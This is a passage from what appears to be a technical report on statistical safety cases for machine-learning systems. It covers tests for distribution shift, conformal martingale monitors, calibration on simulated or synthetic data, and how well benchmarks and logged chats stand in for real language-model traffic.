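The audit is useful mainly because it records the target distribution, along with a reason and a source that others can challenge. For example, a pilot might object to a normal distribution of vertical rates because aircraft spend most of their time level or in steady climbs and descents, which would give several peaks instead of one.

Audits also show where the data differ from the target distribution. Splitting the divergence for relative altitude into contributions from each bin shows that most of the mismatch lies between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet from the aircraft's own altitude. Engineers can then decide whether to simulate more encounters in that range or correct the target. A large divergence in a single parameter is enough to reveal a mismatch, because the joint distributions must be at least as far apart as the distributions of any one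 parameter. The coverage bound might still hold if the model's errors are similar across the affected range.

The DLR team proposes replacing its assumed targets with distributions from operational surveillance data. To support a coverage bound, the records should be a random sample of whole encounters from the airspace where the system will operate, with all the parameters of each encounter kept together so that engineers can compare combinations. The records should also include how pilots responded and how close the aircraft came to each other. If the records cover several years, an engineer can build the target from the earlier ones and measure its distance from the latest to estimate roughly how far the next year's traffic might depart from the target.

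## Testing for shift between calibration and deployment

An audit's reliability depends on how accurately its target distribution describes deployment. Once a system is on trial or in service, engineers can instead compare the calibration data with cases collected from deployment. Statistical tests can provide strong evidence that the two distributions differ, but they are much worse at showing that the distributions match, which the coverage bound requires.

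### Two-sample and classifier tests

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that both samples come from one distribution. If they do, it makes no difference which cases carry the label "calibration" and which "deployment". Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the permutation version:

1. Compute a statistic that measures how far apart the two samples are.
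2. Pool all the cases, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Reject the hypothesis if the real statistic is larger than all but, say, 5% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose an engineer draws 50 encounters from the shuttle's August log, 2 of them with children, and 50 from the first days of September, 9 of them with children. Randomly shuffling the 100 encounters between the two samples produces a gap of seven or more children about 5.1% of the time. The test therefore does not reject exchangeability at the 5% level, even though the share of encounters with children rose from 4% in the first sample to 18% in the second.

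Camera images offer no single number to count, so kernel tests use a measure of similarity, k, between any two cases. The statistic is

average k within calibration + average k within deployment − 2 × average k between the two.

It is close to zero when the samples match and grows when cases resemble their own sample more than the other.

A classifier can also test for shift. The engineer splits both samples in half, trains a classifier on the first halves to predict which sample a case came from, and tests it on the second halves. If the distributions match, the classifier can do no better on average than a coin toss. With 100 held-out cases, 59 or more correct predictions is evidence of a difference at the 5% level.

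Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests for distribution shift on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added noise, rotated images or removed images of one class, and recorded how often each test detected the change. The best method overall tested each output of the image classifier already in use separately, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

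| Deployment images | Best method, all shifts | Classifier test, all shifts | Best method, small shifts | Best method, one class thinned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% | 54% | 70% |

The last column most closely resembles a change in the shuttle's mix of pedestrians. With 100 images, the test detected the change 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

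Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which researchers had assumed were split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this did not appear to harm the classifier's accuracy. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that look most typical of deployment and checking the system's accuracy on those.

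### Margins and power

An ordinary test assumes that calibration and deployment match unless the data give strong evidence against it, so a small sample favours the developer. Suppose an engineer checks the shuttle's 1% miss rate on 100 encounters with known outcomes. At the 5% level, the test rejects the 1% rate only if there are four or more misses. If the true miss rate has doubled to 2%, the test has an 86% chance of failing to detect the increase.

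To support the claim that deployment matches calibration, the engineer has to assume that the difference exceeds a stated margin and drop that assumption only if the data rule it out. An equivalence test does this, as does its one-sided form, a non-inferiority test. With a 2% limit on the miss rate and 1,000 labelled encounters, the shuttle passes if it has at most 12 misses. A shuttle with a true miss rate of 2% has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 1% has about a 79% chance. The 79% is the test's power, the probability that a good enough shuttle passes.

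The engineer must set the margin before seeing the results, as with the limits in an audit. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this rule to agents that modify their own prompts, memory or tools. Before anyone evaluates an update, the developer sets how much each protected capability may decline. The developer then tests the frozen update on fresh cases.

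Tests on inputs need far larger samples to reach a useful margin. If two distributions are at total variation distance d, and a classifier is given equal numbers of cases from each, it can identify their origin with an accuracy of at most (1 + d)/2. A distance of 0.01 could double a 1% miss rate, but the best possible classifier would be only 50.5% accurate. The accuracy test needs about 62,000 held-out cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from chance at the 5% significance level.

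High-dimensional inputs make matters worse. Some statisticians believed that kernel tests kept their power as the number of dimensions grew. Reddi and colleagues point out that supporting simulations had moved the average in every dimension at once, which makes the distributions easier to tell apart as dimensions are added. When they held the KL divergence constant instead, power fell. For two normal distributions with the usual kernel width, the kernel statistic is roughly

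δ² / (e · (d + 2)),

where δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, d is now the number of dimensions and e is about 2.718. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 shrinks the statistic 98-fold, although the KL divergence has not changed. Dusk alters a whole camera image and should remain easy to detect. A phone in a pedestrian's hand affects few pixels, and a general-purpose test could easily overlook it.

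Rare cases also limit what a test for shift can detect. If a new kind of case makes up 0.1% of deployment, an engineer needs 2,995 deployment cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One appearance is weak evidence of a shift, because randomly shuffling two equal-sized samples would put that case in the deployment sample half the time. If the kind appears five times, all in deployment, the chance of that happening in a shuffle is about 3%, but a 95% chance of seeing five takes about 9,150 deployment cases. Such cases can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, which is a tenth of an alpha of 0.01 but equal to an alpha of 0.001.

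As with the town's priority rule, no sample of inputs can reveal a pure conditional shift. Comparing scores can reveal one because each score depends on the outcome, and using a single number per case avoids the problem of dimensions. But a general-purpose test can still be weak at detecting the changes that matter for the bound. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap, across all values, between the shares of two samples that lie below a value. With 1,000 scores in each sample, it rejects at the 5% level when that gap exceeds about 6 percentage points. A rise in misses from 1% to 2% produces a gap of only one point at the threshold, so counting misses is a better test of this claim.

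### Betting against exchangeability

These tests assume that the engineer runs them once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. An engineer who runs a fresh 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by treating the data as a betting game in which nobody can expect to profit while the cases are exchangeable.

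Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a rule called the Simple Jumper. For a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, it works like this:

1. Rank the new case among the n cases so far, including itself. Its p-value is (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores)/n, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Before the first case, divide a capital of 1 equally among three accounts. One bets on small p-values, one bets on large p-values and one does not bet.
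3. Before each case, take 1% from every account and share it out equally among the three.
4. Multiply the first account by 1.5 − p and the second by 0.5 + p. Leave the third alone.
5. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 100.

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each multiplier averages 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, the capital then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the engineer watches. Eighteen consecutive p-values of 0.1 would set off the alarm.

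Vovk and colleagues tried this on models that predict wine quality, which they trained and calibrated on white wines before switching to reds. With a neural network and the signed prediction error as the score, the median alarm came after 55 red wines. With another model and the absolute error, the median was 720, and at least a quarter of runs produced no alarm. In one run the capital grew and then stopped growing, because the pool of earlier cases by then contained so many red wines that new ones no longer looked unusual.

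The bet also has to suit the kind of change. Suppose the shuttle's August log is so large that new cases hardly affect the ranking, and that 1% of encounters in service now have errors larger than almost any in the log. This roughly doubles the miss rate. But an account that always bets on small p-values still shrinks by about 4.0% in a typical encounter, compared with 4.4% when nothing has changed, so the Simple Jumper will almost certainly not raise an alarm.

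A different bet can target misses directly by doubling the capital whenever p is 0.01 or less and shrinking it by about 1% otherwise. This bet is still fair under exchangeability. If the miss rate doubled, the capital would typically reach 100 after about 1,200 encounters.

### Harmful shifts that martingales missed

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested the martingale approach on simulated data with two overlapping classes. Raising one class's share of the data from 25% to 75% cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

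The martingales missed the shift when it was present from the first case. They did not grow because the sequence contained only shifted cases, which were exchangeable with each other. A martingale can only detect changes within its sequence, so it cannot detect a difference from calibration data left out of that sequence. For a coverage bound, the engineer therefore has to start the sequence with the calibration cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried starting with 100 unshifted cases. This helped, but the martingales still detected the shift in only a small fraction of the 50 runs.

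The martingales also handled gradual changes poorly. In one test the class share rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which was harmless, and in another from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved much the same in both tests and had little power in either. They consistently detected a faster change, from 10% to 90% in large steps.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose testing directly for a harmful rise in the error rate. Their method computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence limit during deployment, and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit stays valid however often the engineer checks it. In one experiment, they applied the method to prediction sets for CIFAR-10 images under three levels of artificial fog, with a target miss rate of 10% and a tolerance of five percentage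 points. Only the heaviest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

This suits a safety case better because the tolerance is defined in terms of the miss rate. But the method still starts from the assumption that no harmful rise has occurred. If it raises no alarm after 50 encounters, the most likely explanation may be that 50 encounters are too few. To claim that the miss rate is acceptable, the engineer also needs an upper limit on the rate in service.

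### Separating kinds of shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) runs two martingales side by side. The main one uses scores that depend on outcomes. The other uses only inputs, measuring the distance from each new input to its nearest neighbour in the training data. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration scores to match the new inputs, and the main martingale then tests against the reweighted scores. Alarms from both suggest a covariate shift too severe for reweighting. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a conditional shift.

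In a test on data from a US survey of medical spending, the mix of people changed after 500 cases in a way that made prediction easier. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had risen. WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals, kept coverage at the 90% target and raised no alarm.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how long different methods took to detect a harmful conditional shift, with the chance of a false alarm held to 1%.

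| Data | WATCH, average delay in cases | Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, average delay in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Ordinary martingales detected shifts about as fast as WATCH here, whereas some failed in Podkopaev and Ramdas, where the task was different. Prinster and colleagues supplied a calibration set and tested conditional shifts, while the martingales that failed had seen at most 100 unshifted cases before the class proportions changed. The speed also has a drawback, since ordinary martingales respond to harmless changes and WATCH responds to any change that its weights do not explain.

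The diagnosis of a conditional shift is less reliable than the alarm because it depends on the input martingale detecting no change, and the martingale could miss a small change in high-dimensional inputs. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes correct weights, which WATCH has to estimate. Early versions of the paper left out a condition under which successive p-values are independent. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations, and they report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

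Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, instead ranks each case only among earlier cases with the same label, so a change in how often each label occurs has no effect on the p-values. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, a martingale of this kind reached about 10¹⁰, which is evidence that the appearance of the digits had changed. A martingale that responded only to the labels passed 10¹⁸. For the shuttle, an engineer could rank children only among children and adults only among adults. The start of term would then not affect the capital, but the new priority rule should make it grow.

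### Repair after a shift

Detecting a shift does not restore the guarantee. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a gate that answers a user's request only when a model's guess at the user's intent looks reliable. The gate had to be right on at least 90% of the requests it answered. About 6% of the requests in the original pool matched none of the known intents.

When Priye and colleagues increased that share to 30%, the old gate was right only 75.3% of the time. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the gate then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, which was below the target.

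They also simulated a conditional shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot repair this kind of shift, but recalibrating on fresh labels can help. At a severity of 5%, recalibration restored accuracy to 91.3%, with the gate answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed, so the gate had to refuse every request.

Monitoring gave little protection in the meantime. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic and examined two signals at 40 checkpoints. It detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Priye and colleagues conclude that such monitoring reacts too slowly to protect requests the gate has already answered.

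### Using the deployment sample for calibration

If the engineer has enough labelled cases from deployment to verify that the August threshold still works, the engineer could use those cases to set the threshold instead, because the two uses of the data are mathematically almost the same.

In the equivalence test with 1,000 encounters and a limit of 2%, the August threshold of 1.8 metres passes if at most 12 of the new errors exceed it, which means that it must be at least as large as the 988th smallest. An engineer who calibrated on the new sample alone, and wanted 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 2%, would choose that 988th smallest error as the threshold. The August threshold therefore passes only if it is at least as large as the one the engineer would have chosen from the new data, so once the new sample exists, the August data add nothing to this guarantee.

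Verifying still has advantages over recalibrating. Verification only requires someone to record whether each person ended up outside the circle, while recalibration requires the error in metres. Verification also leaves an approved component unchanged. If the engineer recalibrates, the same 1,000 encounters cannot serve as an independent check of the new threshold. Lonkar similarly argues that a sample that has influenced an update to an agent is no longer fresh for testing that update.

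Neither option helps with a first approval, when there may be no deployment sample. A threshold set in September will also need checking again by December.

### Monitors as triggers for reassessment

No test can rule out a shift in the months ahead, so it is more defensible to use monitoring to decide when the existing evidence no longer applies. Vovk and colleagues propose using it this way, to signal that a model needs retraining. In a safety case, the sub-claim would be that the operator will notice a stated rise in the miss rate within a stated number of encounters, and will then restrict or stop the service.

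The engineer can work out how many extra misses would occur during that delay. With the bet on misses described above, a doubling of the shuttle's miss rate takes about 1,200 encounters to trigger an alarm. In that time the circle would miss about 24 people instead of 12. If 12 extra misses are too many, the operator needs a wider circle from the start, because the alarm would come too late to prevent them. An alarm should also lead to a definite action, such as putting a human driver on board while engineers label new encounters and revisit the claims about proportions and outcomes.

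When a monitor runs for months without a shift, its betting capital tends to dwindle, and the capital can take a long time to recover once a shift comes. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use the CUSUM procedure, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. This gives up the 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Instead, with an alarm level of 10,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 cases on average.

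It is usually worth monitoring inputs as well, because this needs no outcomes and can be quick. In the wine experiment, a score based only on the distance to the nearest training case had a median delay of 29 wines, shorter than that of any score that used outcomes. For the shuttle, such a monitor could flag the return of the pupils within days, while engineers were still measuring where each pedestrian went. They would still need those measurements to tell whether the circle was now too small.

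## Calibrating on simulated or synthetic data

Before a first approval there may be no deployment sample to test or calibrate on, and the most important cases are the hardest to collect. Suppose one shuttle encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision if nobody intervened. Calibrating an alarm to miss at most 1% of these encounters requires at least 99 of them. An engineer would have to record about 990,000 real encounters and let the shuttle drive on in the dangerous ones. A simulator can produce 99 collisions in an afternoon without hurting anyone. Physical trials are slow even when failure is harmless. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report success rates from only a few trials, often 20 to 40.

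The ranking argument works for simulated cases, but it then covers only a new run of the same simulator. Suppose 999 simulated encounters give the shuttle a threshold of 1.2 metres, but real people end up further than that from their forecast positions 4% of the time. The 1% bound is correct for simulated people but not for real ones, and a million more simulated encounters would not reveal the difference. The simulated demands at Sizewell B had the same limitation.

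### Three parts of the sim-to-real claim

Applying the bound to real encounters requires a claim in the safety case that the simulator resembles deployment. This sim-to-real claim has three parts, which need separate evidence.

Calibrating on simulated data relies partly on the model responding to simulated inputs as it would to real ones. A simulated street scene can look real to a person but have lighting or textures that mislead a neural network. Badithela and colleagues list lighting and textures among the mismatches that affect robots. The most direct check is to recreate real scenes in the simulator and compare the model's scores on the two versions.

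Images forecast by a neural network can become less realistic the further ahead it predicts. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict whether a vehicle will stay safe by forecasting its next camera images and using a second network to estimate the risk from them. Small errors compound from one forecast to the next, until the images differ so much from the training data that the second network's estimates become unreliable. Mao and colleagues adapt that network to the forecast images without new labels, which substantially reduced false positives in their tests on two simulated tasks and a physical model car.

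Simulated behaviour and physics must be right too. For a robot arm this includes friction and contact between objects, and for the shuttle it includes how people react to an approaching bus. Random variation also matters. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) re-examined a controller for a small wheeled robot. Its designers had allowed for differences between a simple model and a detailed simulator, but had assumed that the simulator always responds to a given command the same way. Sangeerth and colleagues ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting position in a simulator with random variation, and 44 runs ended in collisions.

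The remaining part of the claim is that each kind of case occurs as often in simulation as in service. Even if a simulator's images and physics are perfect, someone still has to decide how many children to include. This part is the easiest to fix, because an engineer with an operational profile can reweight the simulated cases, although reweighting cannot correct errors in the physics.

An overall miss rate that matches reality is weak evidence for the claim, because errors in different parts of the simulator can cancel out. In August, children make up 5% of the shuttle's real encounters, and the circle misses 10.5% of children and 0.5% of adults. Suppose 15% of the simulator's encounters are with children, but it makes them too predictable, so the circle misses only 3.8% of them. The overall miss rate is 1% both in the simulator and in reality. If children made up 30% of encounters, the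 simulator would predict a miss rate of 1.5%, but the real rate would be 3.5%.

### Calibrating only on simulated data

The simplest design takes every calibration case from the simulator. Allowing for the distance between simulated and real scores could correct the bound, but simulated data alone cannot show how large that distance is.

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) tested this design on an image classifier in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. They calibrated it on images generated by Stable Diffusion and measured coverage on real photographs from 30 classes. Coverage fell below the 95% target for some classes. The quality of the generated images varied between classes. The generated images of Siberian huskies, for example, differed considerably from real photographs.

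A guarantee of this type is conditional on the source of the data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, for example, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, on recorded robot runs. A safety filter then learns from the predicted futures which actions to override. The predictions can be badly wrong where the world model lacks data. In one case, the training data never showed a car entering a danger zone, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe position.

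Seo and colleagues' safety filter avoids any action whose predicted result is too uncertain, as measured by the disagreement among several networks. Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty limit from held-out runs, with one score per run. It guarantees that the uncertainty of a step from the same distribution as the world model's data will fall below the limit with at least a chosen probability. If those data come from a simulator, the guarantee covers simulated steps. It also limits only how often the filter rejects familiar situations, not how often it accepts dangerous ones. Tests in simulation and on a robot arm provide separate evidence that the filter prevents failures.

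### Calibrating a simulated score on real outcomes

A developer can instead use the simulator only to compute the score and set the threshold from real outcomes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use this design for systems that warn a driver of danger:

1. Collect real situations that turned out to be unsafe.
2. For each one, run the simulator from the moment when a warning would have been useful, and record how safe the predicted future looks.
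3. Set the threshold so that the required share of these predictions fall below it.
4. In service, warn the driver whenever the prediction for the current situation falls below the threshold.

The guarantee on missed warnings holds however poor the simulator is, because the ranking argument does not depend on what the score means. A poor simulator causes false alarms instead. If its predictions were pure noise, a system that caught 95% of unsafe situations would also warn in about 95% of safe ones. Luo and colleagues tested their method on two sets of real driving data, using an existing program to forecast the movements of nearby vehicles. The share of missed warnings stayed within the limit, and the false-alarm rate was below 1% in many set-ups. When they made the scores worse, false alarms increased but missed warnings did not.

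The shuttle's original threshold already follows this design, since the forecaster is a simple simulator of pedestrians and the radius of the circle comes from real errors.

The method still needs real unsafe situations. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough for a 5% limit on missed warnings. They also proved that with T unsafe examples and a limit of ε, a system that uses only the order of the scores must give false alarms in at least 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations. For 30 examples and a 1% limit, that is at least 69%, even if the simulator is perfect.

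Luo and colleagues used about 50 unsafe examples in most of their experiments. Existing driving records contain that many because the researchers counted a situation as unsafe when another vehicle came too close, which is much more common than a crash. The guarantee therefore covers close approaches. A claim about crashes would need either crash records or evidence that the system catches crashes as reliably as close approaches.

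The real examples must also be exchangeable with future unsafe situations. If conditions change, the developer can recalibrate with a few dozen new examples, but these become harder to collect once the system is in use, because calibration requires knowing what would have happened without a warning, and drivers who hear one will usually brake. Luo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee is more useful to an individual driver than to the owner of a large fleet, because it can still hold when many warnings fail together. They did not find strongly correlated failures in their driving data.

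### Correcting simulated results with a small real sample

A third design combines many simulated cases with a few real ones. Its best-known form is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few measurements. To estimate an average, the method adds two terms:

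average of N simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over n matched pairs.

The second term, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose the shuttle's circle misses the person in 0.6% of 10,000 simulated encounters. The engineer also records 500 real encounters and recreates each one in the simulator. The circle misses 9 of the real people and 4 of the simulated ones. In 3 of the encounters, it misses both. The rectifier is (9 − 4)/500, or 1 percentage point, so the estimated real miss rate is 1.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.0 point. The real encounters alone would give an estimate of 1.8%, with a margin of about 1.2 points.

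The 10,000 simulations are therefore worth about 120 extra real encounters. Unlimited simulation would raise this only to about 135, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 pairs. A simulator that often disagrees with reality can even make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the simulated results by an adjustable weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight and, with a suitable weight, at least as precise as one from real results alone.

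The same approach can help set a threshold, because Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a method for percentiles. An engineer could calculate a confidence interval for the 99th percentile of the forecast error and use its upper end as the radius of the circle.

Badithela and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 and computed 90% confidence intervals for the average score.

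| Control software and starting positions | Matched pairs | Extra simulations | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, five positions | 60 | Up to 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 60 | Over 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three positions | 60 | Over 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the tests include one difficult starting position. The simulator's results correctly identified this position as harder than the others, but they did not predict which trials from the three easier positions would go better. A simulator's value therefore depends on the mix of test cases as well as on its physics.

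In the first experiment, the simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The narrower interval is useful for comparing robots, but it is still too wide to support a claim about a 1% failure rate.

The method also assumes that the matched pairs and the extra simulations come from the same distribution as deployment. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but took the extra simulated objects from a separate online collection. They removed simulated objects with no real counterpart in category or shape, but this does not make the proportions of different kinds of objects match. The rectifier measures the simulator's bias on the real objects, which may differ from its bias on the extra ones. They acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

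### Conformal prediction with synthetic data

Bashari and colleagues use synthetic data to set a conformal threshold directly. They start with the threshold from the synthetic scores but keep it between two of the real scores. They choose these two scores based on the sizes of the data sets and the target coverage.

Bashari and colleagues' main image experiment used 15 real photographs, 1,000 generated images and a coverage target of 95%. With real data alone, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases, so ordinary conformal prediction returned every possible label. With the settings they chose, their method in effect uses the synthetic threshold or the highest of the 15 real scores, whichever is higher. A new real score is the highest of 16 with probability 1/16, so coverage is at least 15/16, or 93.75%, however bad the generated images are. In the experiments, coverage stayed within the theoretical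 limits and the prediction sets were smaller than with real data alone.

The method is attractive for a safety case because its worst-case guarantee does not depend on the generator. However, with m real cases, that guarantee can be at most m/(m + 1) unless the method returns every possible answer. A worst-case guarantee of 99% therefore requires at least 99 real cases, which must be exchangeable with those in deployment. Synthetic data can make the threshold more stable and the prediction sets smaller, but it cannot replace these real cases.

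*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) takes a related approach, combining a prediction set from the real data with one from the pooled real and synthetic data. The user chooses an additional error tolerance in advance, and a safety case would have to include that tolerance in its stated miss rate.

### Measuring the gap on hardware

Engineers can also measure how far a simulator departs from a real machine and add that difference to their simulations. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applies this method to a four-legged robot and to the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. The researchers modelled both with the same simple equations for a vehicle that drives forward and turns.

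For each measurement, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its actual movement with the model's prediction. The largest difference in N independent measurements is their estimate of the gap. The formula for failure-free tests gives the confidence in this estimate. For the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a gap of 0.198, on a scale that combines position and heading. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of further measurements would not exceed this gap, and a total of 2,400 measurements agreed with this. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 measurements, enough for a bound that covers at least 97% of further measurements with the same confidence.

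They then added random disturbances up to the size of the gap between simulation and hardware, and looked for controllers that avoided obstacles in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence. These controllers succeeded in all 40 test runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. The results are encouraging, but on their own they only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%.

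The bound on the gap needs its own claim of representativeness, because it covers only positions and commands drawn the same way as in the measurements. In service, the controller chooses the commands. Suppose sharp turns make up 2% of the random commands but 20% of those in service, and every difference above 0.198 occurs during a sharp turn. The share of steps with a difference above 0.198 could then rise from 0.5% to 5%. Akella and colleagues expect the right sampling method to vary by system and see this as a major subject for future work.

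The unit of measurement also matters, because each Robotarium measurement covers one 0.033-second step, while a run can last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps independently exceed the gap, about 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one step that does. Not all of these runs would crash, but the simulations do not cover them. Measuring the largest difference over a whole run would avoid this problem, though each measurement would take longer.

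The simulation also draws a new disturbance at every step, so disturbances in opposite directions tend to cancel. But a worn wheel might pull the robot left at every step. Each error could be well within the measured gap, yet together they could take the robot much further off course than the simulation predicts.

Sangeerth and colleagues calculate a limit on the sim-to-real gap that varies with the robot's position and command, which can be less conservative than a single limit for every situation. But they use no hardware. They measure the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. A safety case that used their result would still need evidence for that assumption.

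### Official positions on simulated evidence

EASA's Concept Paper prefers real data for testing, except for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower calculations. The exception is reasonable because the slower calculation supplies the correct answer. If a neural network replaces a detailed airflow simulation, an engineer can calibrate the network's error against that simulation without a sim-to-real gap. The calibration inputs still have to occur in the right proportions, and any claim about a real aircraft also depends on the accuracy of the original simulation.

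This preference is not binding. EASA describes the Concept Paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, although it can refer to the paper in individual certification projects.

Under United Nations guidance on automated driving, manufacturers who rely on virtual tests should provide a credibility assessment of whether their simulation tools are accurate enough for the intended use. The guidance is not law and is separate from the draft UN regulation that requires a safety case.

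A credibility assessment can support the claim about physics and behaviour, for example by comparing simulated braking distances with test-track measurements. But even agreement to within a few centimetres cannot show how often people will step out in front of the shuttle.

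## Language model calibration sets and real user traffic

A chatbot developer can take test prompts from a public benchmark, pay people to attack the model, or download a million logged conversations. A coverage bound calibrated on any of these is valid for new cases from the same source. The developer still has to show that prompts from that source represent what the product's users will send.

In Mouzouni's results, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, has a reliability level of 89.8% on a set of grade-school mathematics questions and 66.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects. Each figure can be correct for its own questions, but neither applies to a product whose customers ask about their tax returns.

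### An ODD for a language model

The provider controls part of a language model's ODD: the app, the model version, the standing instructions that come before each conversation, the tools the model can use, and the maximum document length. Software can enforce these limits, much as the shuttle stops in snow.

The rest of the ODD covers what people ask for. A provider can list kinds of request, such as coding help or medical questions, but the list excludes very little because a general assistant is supposed to accept almost anything. Some researchers doubt that open-ended requests have a definable distribution. A more modest option is to name one product and one period, such as "messages in the consumer app in March". The operational profile is then the share of each kind of request in that month's logs, which the provider can measure.

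### Where the cases come from

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared several sources of test cases with real use and analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their sample and four other common sources each exclude some users.

| Source | Who or what supplies the cases | What is missing |
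|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and HarmBench | 920 harmful requests compiled by researchers | Ordinary requests and newer attacks |
| OpenAI's Challenging Prompts | Real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved | Prompts on which only a new model would fail |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a public website for trying out chatbots | Most private and workplace use |
| WildChat | People who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023–24 and agreed to publish their chats | People unwilling to publish, and uses that depend on newer models |
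| ChatGPT sample of 2025–26 | Users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models | Business accounts, Temporary Chats, software that calls the model directly, the coding agent Codex, and chats with attached files |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a safety test. The test needs enough cases (statistical sufficiency), its inputs must represent those in deployment (distributional validity), and good results must carry over to differently worded requests (structural generalization). Existing benchmarks often meet the first condition for common failures. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 independent prompts without a failure, and AdvBench contains 520 prompts.

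But the second condition does not follow from the first. Suppose a model fails on every request in one language, which accounts for 0.1% of the benchmark's prompts and 10% of the product's traffic. A random sample of 520 benchmark prompts has a 59% chance of containing no failures, although one request in ten fails in service. More generally, Kaur points out that a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the developer can justify an assumption linking the test distribution to the deployment distribution.

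Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure based on the words used, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. Prompts that all concern harmful subjects will naturally resemble each other more than they resemble everyday chat. The figures are therefore good evidence that the benchmarks differ from real traffic, but an engineer can't use them to calculate how many percentage points of coverage would be lost.

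Kaur also points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. The benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Nobody can currently check this because there is no large public collection of real attack traffic.

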